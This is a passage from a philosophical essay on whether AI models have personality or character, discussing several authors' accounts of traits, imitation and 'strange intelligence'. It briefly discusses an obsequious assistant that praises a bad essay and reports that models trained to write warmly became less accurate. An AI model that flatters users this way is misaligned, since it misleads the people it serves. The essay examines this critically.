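If a company runs a thousand identical copies of the logistics program, every copy has a character by MacAskill and Davidson's definition, which does not require individuality. Kaiser and Müller require an individual to behave differently from others in its population, so no copy would have a personality trait relative to the other copies. The model could still have a trait relative to models from other companies.

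MacAskill and Davidson consider the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave developers little freedom to choose an AI's character. They reply that companies with very different cultures succeed side by side, and that the market can't directly shape what an AI does in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare.

In *Personality as Programme*, Izak Tait proposes that a personality consists of beliefs, desires, dispositions and norms. Desires are the goals an agent tries to satisfy, dispositions govern how it reacts to events, and norms limit and shape the values it assigns to things. Tait separates personality from intelligence, consciousness, selfhood and agency, and suggests that engineers could in theory transplant it from one AI model to another.

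On this account, consistent behaviour in response to similar inputs is part of a personality, so the word-overlap heuristic would qualify. That seems too broad. Including all of an agent's beliefs also makes the definition too broad, because two people who differ only in knowing the time of the last train would have different personalities. Nor does the account fully separate personality from intelligence. Tait accepts that the way a model attends to information and draws inferences determines its beliefs, which affect its desires and dispositions. A personality grafted onto a much weaker model might therefore soon change.

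### Is it only an imitation?

Jaiswal says that a language model agent's profile comes from training data and is easy to modify. Both points are reasons to doubt that the profile is a personality, but neither is decisive alone. People also get many of their habits from others, and Mischel and Shoda mention that drugs can change a person's mood for long periods. Ease of change does matter if a trait has to last, so a persona that returns in every new conversation is a better candidate for a personality than one that disappears when a user types one sentence.

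The birthday card leads to a deeper objection, which is that kind behaviour is not enough if kindness means acting for certain reasons. Developers train an assistant on many descriptions of kind people and reward it for replies that sound kind, so it could produce the right words whether or not anything inside it works like concern for the user. An actor who plays a generous man every night for a year behaves very consistently on stage, but the audience doesn't learn whether he is generous himself. The comparison is close if the persona selection model is correct and assistants are characters that a network enacts.

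One reply is that motives affect behaviour, so the right situations can reveal them. A kind assistant and an obsequious one both praise a good essay. They differ when the essay is bad and its writer is about to submit it, because the kind one has a reason to tell the writer that it is bad. An if–then pattern over many such cases is evidence about motives, as it was for the two equally aggressive people. The evidence so far is unfavourable to machines. The models that became less accurate when researchers trained them to write warmly seem to have learned a warm manner more than a concern for users.

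This reply works if a motive is whatever guides behaviour towards a goal, but not if a motive has to be felt, because behaviour alone may never show whether a machine feels anything. Adolphs and Xu take a middle position on animals. They require psychological processes such as emotion but are willing to infer them from behaviour.

The objection is also stronger for some traits than for others. Kindness and honesty depend on the reasons for an action much more than haste and caution do. A solver that always stops after two clues is hasty whatever its reasons, even if it has none. Traits that are settings for a trade-off, such as haste and caution, are therefore the easiest to attribute to machines, and the moral virtues are the hardest.

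### Strange intelligence

Machines also differ from people, and sometimes from one another, in what they can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that an AI system may far exceed people at one task and fail at another that any adult finds easy. A usually reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after a change to the picture that no person would notice. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't.

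Being strange in this sense means being unlike some chosen group, usually humans, which is different from being an individual. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, but that doesn't distinguish one octopus from another. Similarly, if all image classifiers make the same odd mistakes, those mistakes don't distinguish one classifier from another.

An uneven profile of abilities can distinguish individuals when it varies among systems of the same kind. Suppose one system scores 90 on spatial puzzles and 60 on verbal ones, and another scores the reverse. Whether they are equally able depends on how much each kind of puzzle counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no weighting of all possible tasks is uniquely correct. A fair comparison of dispositions therefore has to match systems task by task.

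Even then, these two systems differ in what they can do, whereas personality concerns what a system typically does. One way to tell a habit from a limit is to ask the system to act differently. Language models tend to compare time to a river, but they can stop when asked, so this is a habit. A copy of BERT can't follow such a request. Its reliance on word overlap and its failure on misleading sentences are the same fact, which we can describe as either a habit or a lack of ability.

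Abilities can still give rise to habits. A system that is poor at mental arithmetic but good at programming does well to write a short program for each sum, and may keep doing so even for sums it could manage without one. Another system with the opposite strengths would work the sum out directly. If each system carried its preference over to other kinds of problems, its uneven abilities would have produced a trait.
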